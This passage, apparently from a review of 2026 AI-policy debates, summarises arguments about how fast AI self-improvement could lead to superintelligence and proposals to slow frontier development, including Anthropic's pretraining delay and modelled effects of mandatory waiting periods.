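Narayanan and Kapoor also think few real tasks are like chess, where people fall far short of what is possible. Much of the error in election forecasts, for example, comes from chance, so they expect AI won't do much better than skilled people. If most tasks were like this, an AI could be far faster and cheaper than people without ever being far better, and it might never meet a definition of superintelligence that requires it to outperform experts at virtually everything. The results of 2026 show that in mathematics, at least, it was possible to do much better than the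 best humans. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in management, politics or most of science.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can accept that AI will eventually automate its own development and surpass people without believing this will happen within a few years.

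Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the sceptical case about speed that Naam made in September 2026: AI could automate only short pieces of research, further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and nothing yet showed that progress was accelerating. METR's Anthropic study, published less than six weeks later, weakened the last point but not the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has also become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

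Smith thinks the debate about an intelligence explosion may be the wrong one for AI safety. In Smith's experience, nearly every discussion of the subject is about whether self-improvement is close and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous however long superintelligence takes, so a long interval would not make AI safe. But the interval matters to anyone preparing for superintelligence, because it determines how much they can learn from human-level systems before they face far more capable ones.

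### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up.

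Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's plans are a step in the right direction but don't go far enough. The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and the company can use what it learns in the postponed model.

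A single delay before human-level AI would mostly postpone both human-level AI and superintelligence, but a wait required for every new model would lengthen the time between them. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model and found that they postponed superintelligence by 126 and 37 days, respectively. The delay is longer than a single wait because every new model has to go through one, but it is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

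Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations would be enough to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are needed, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.
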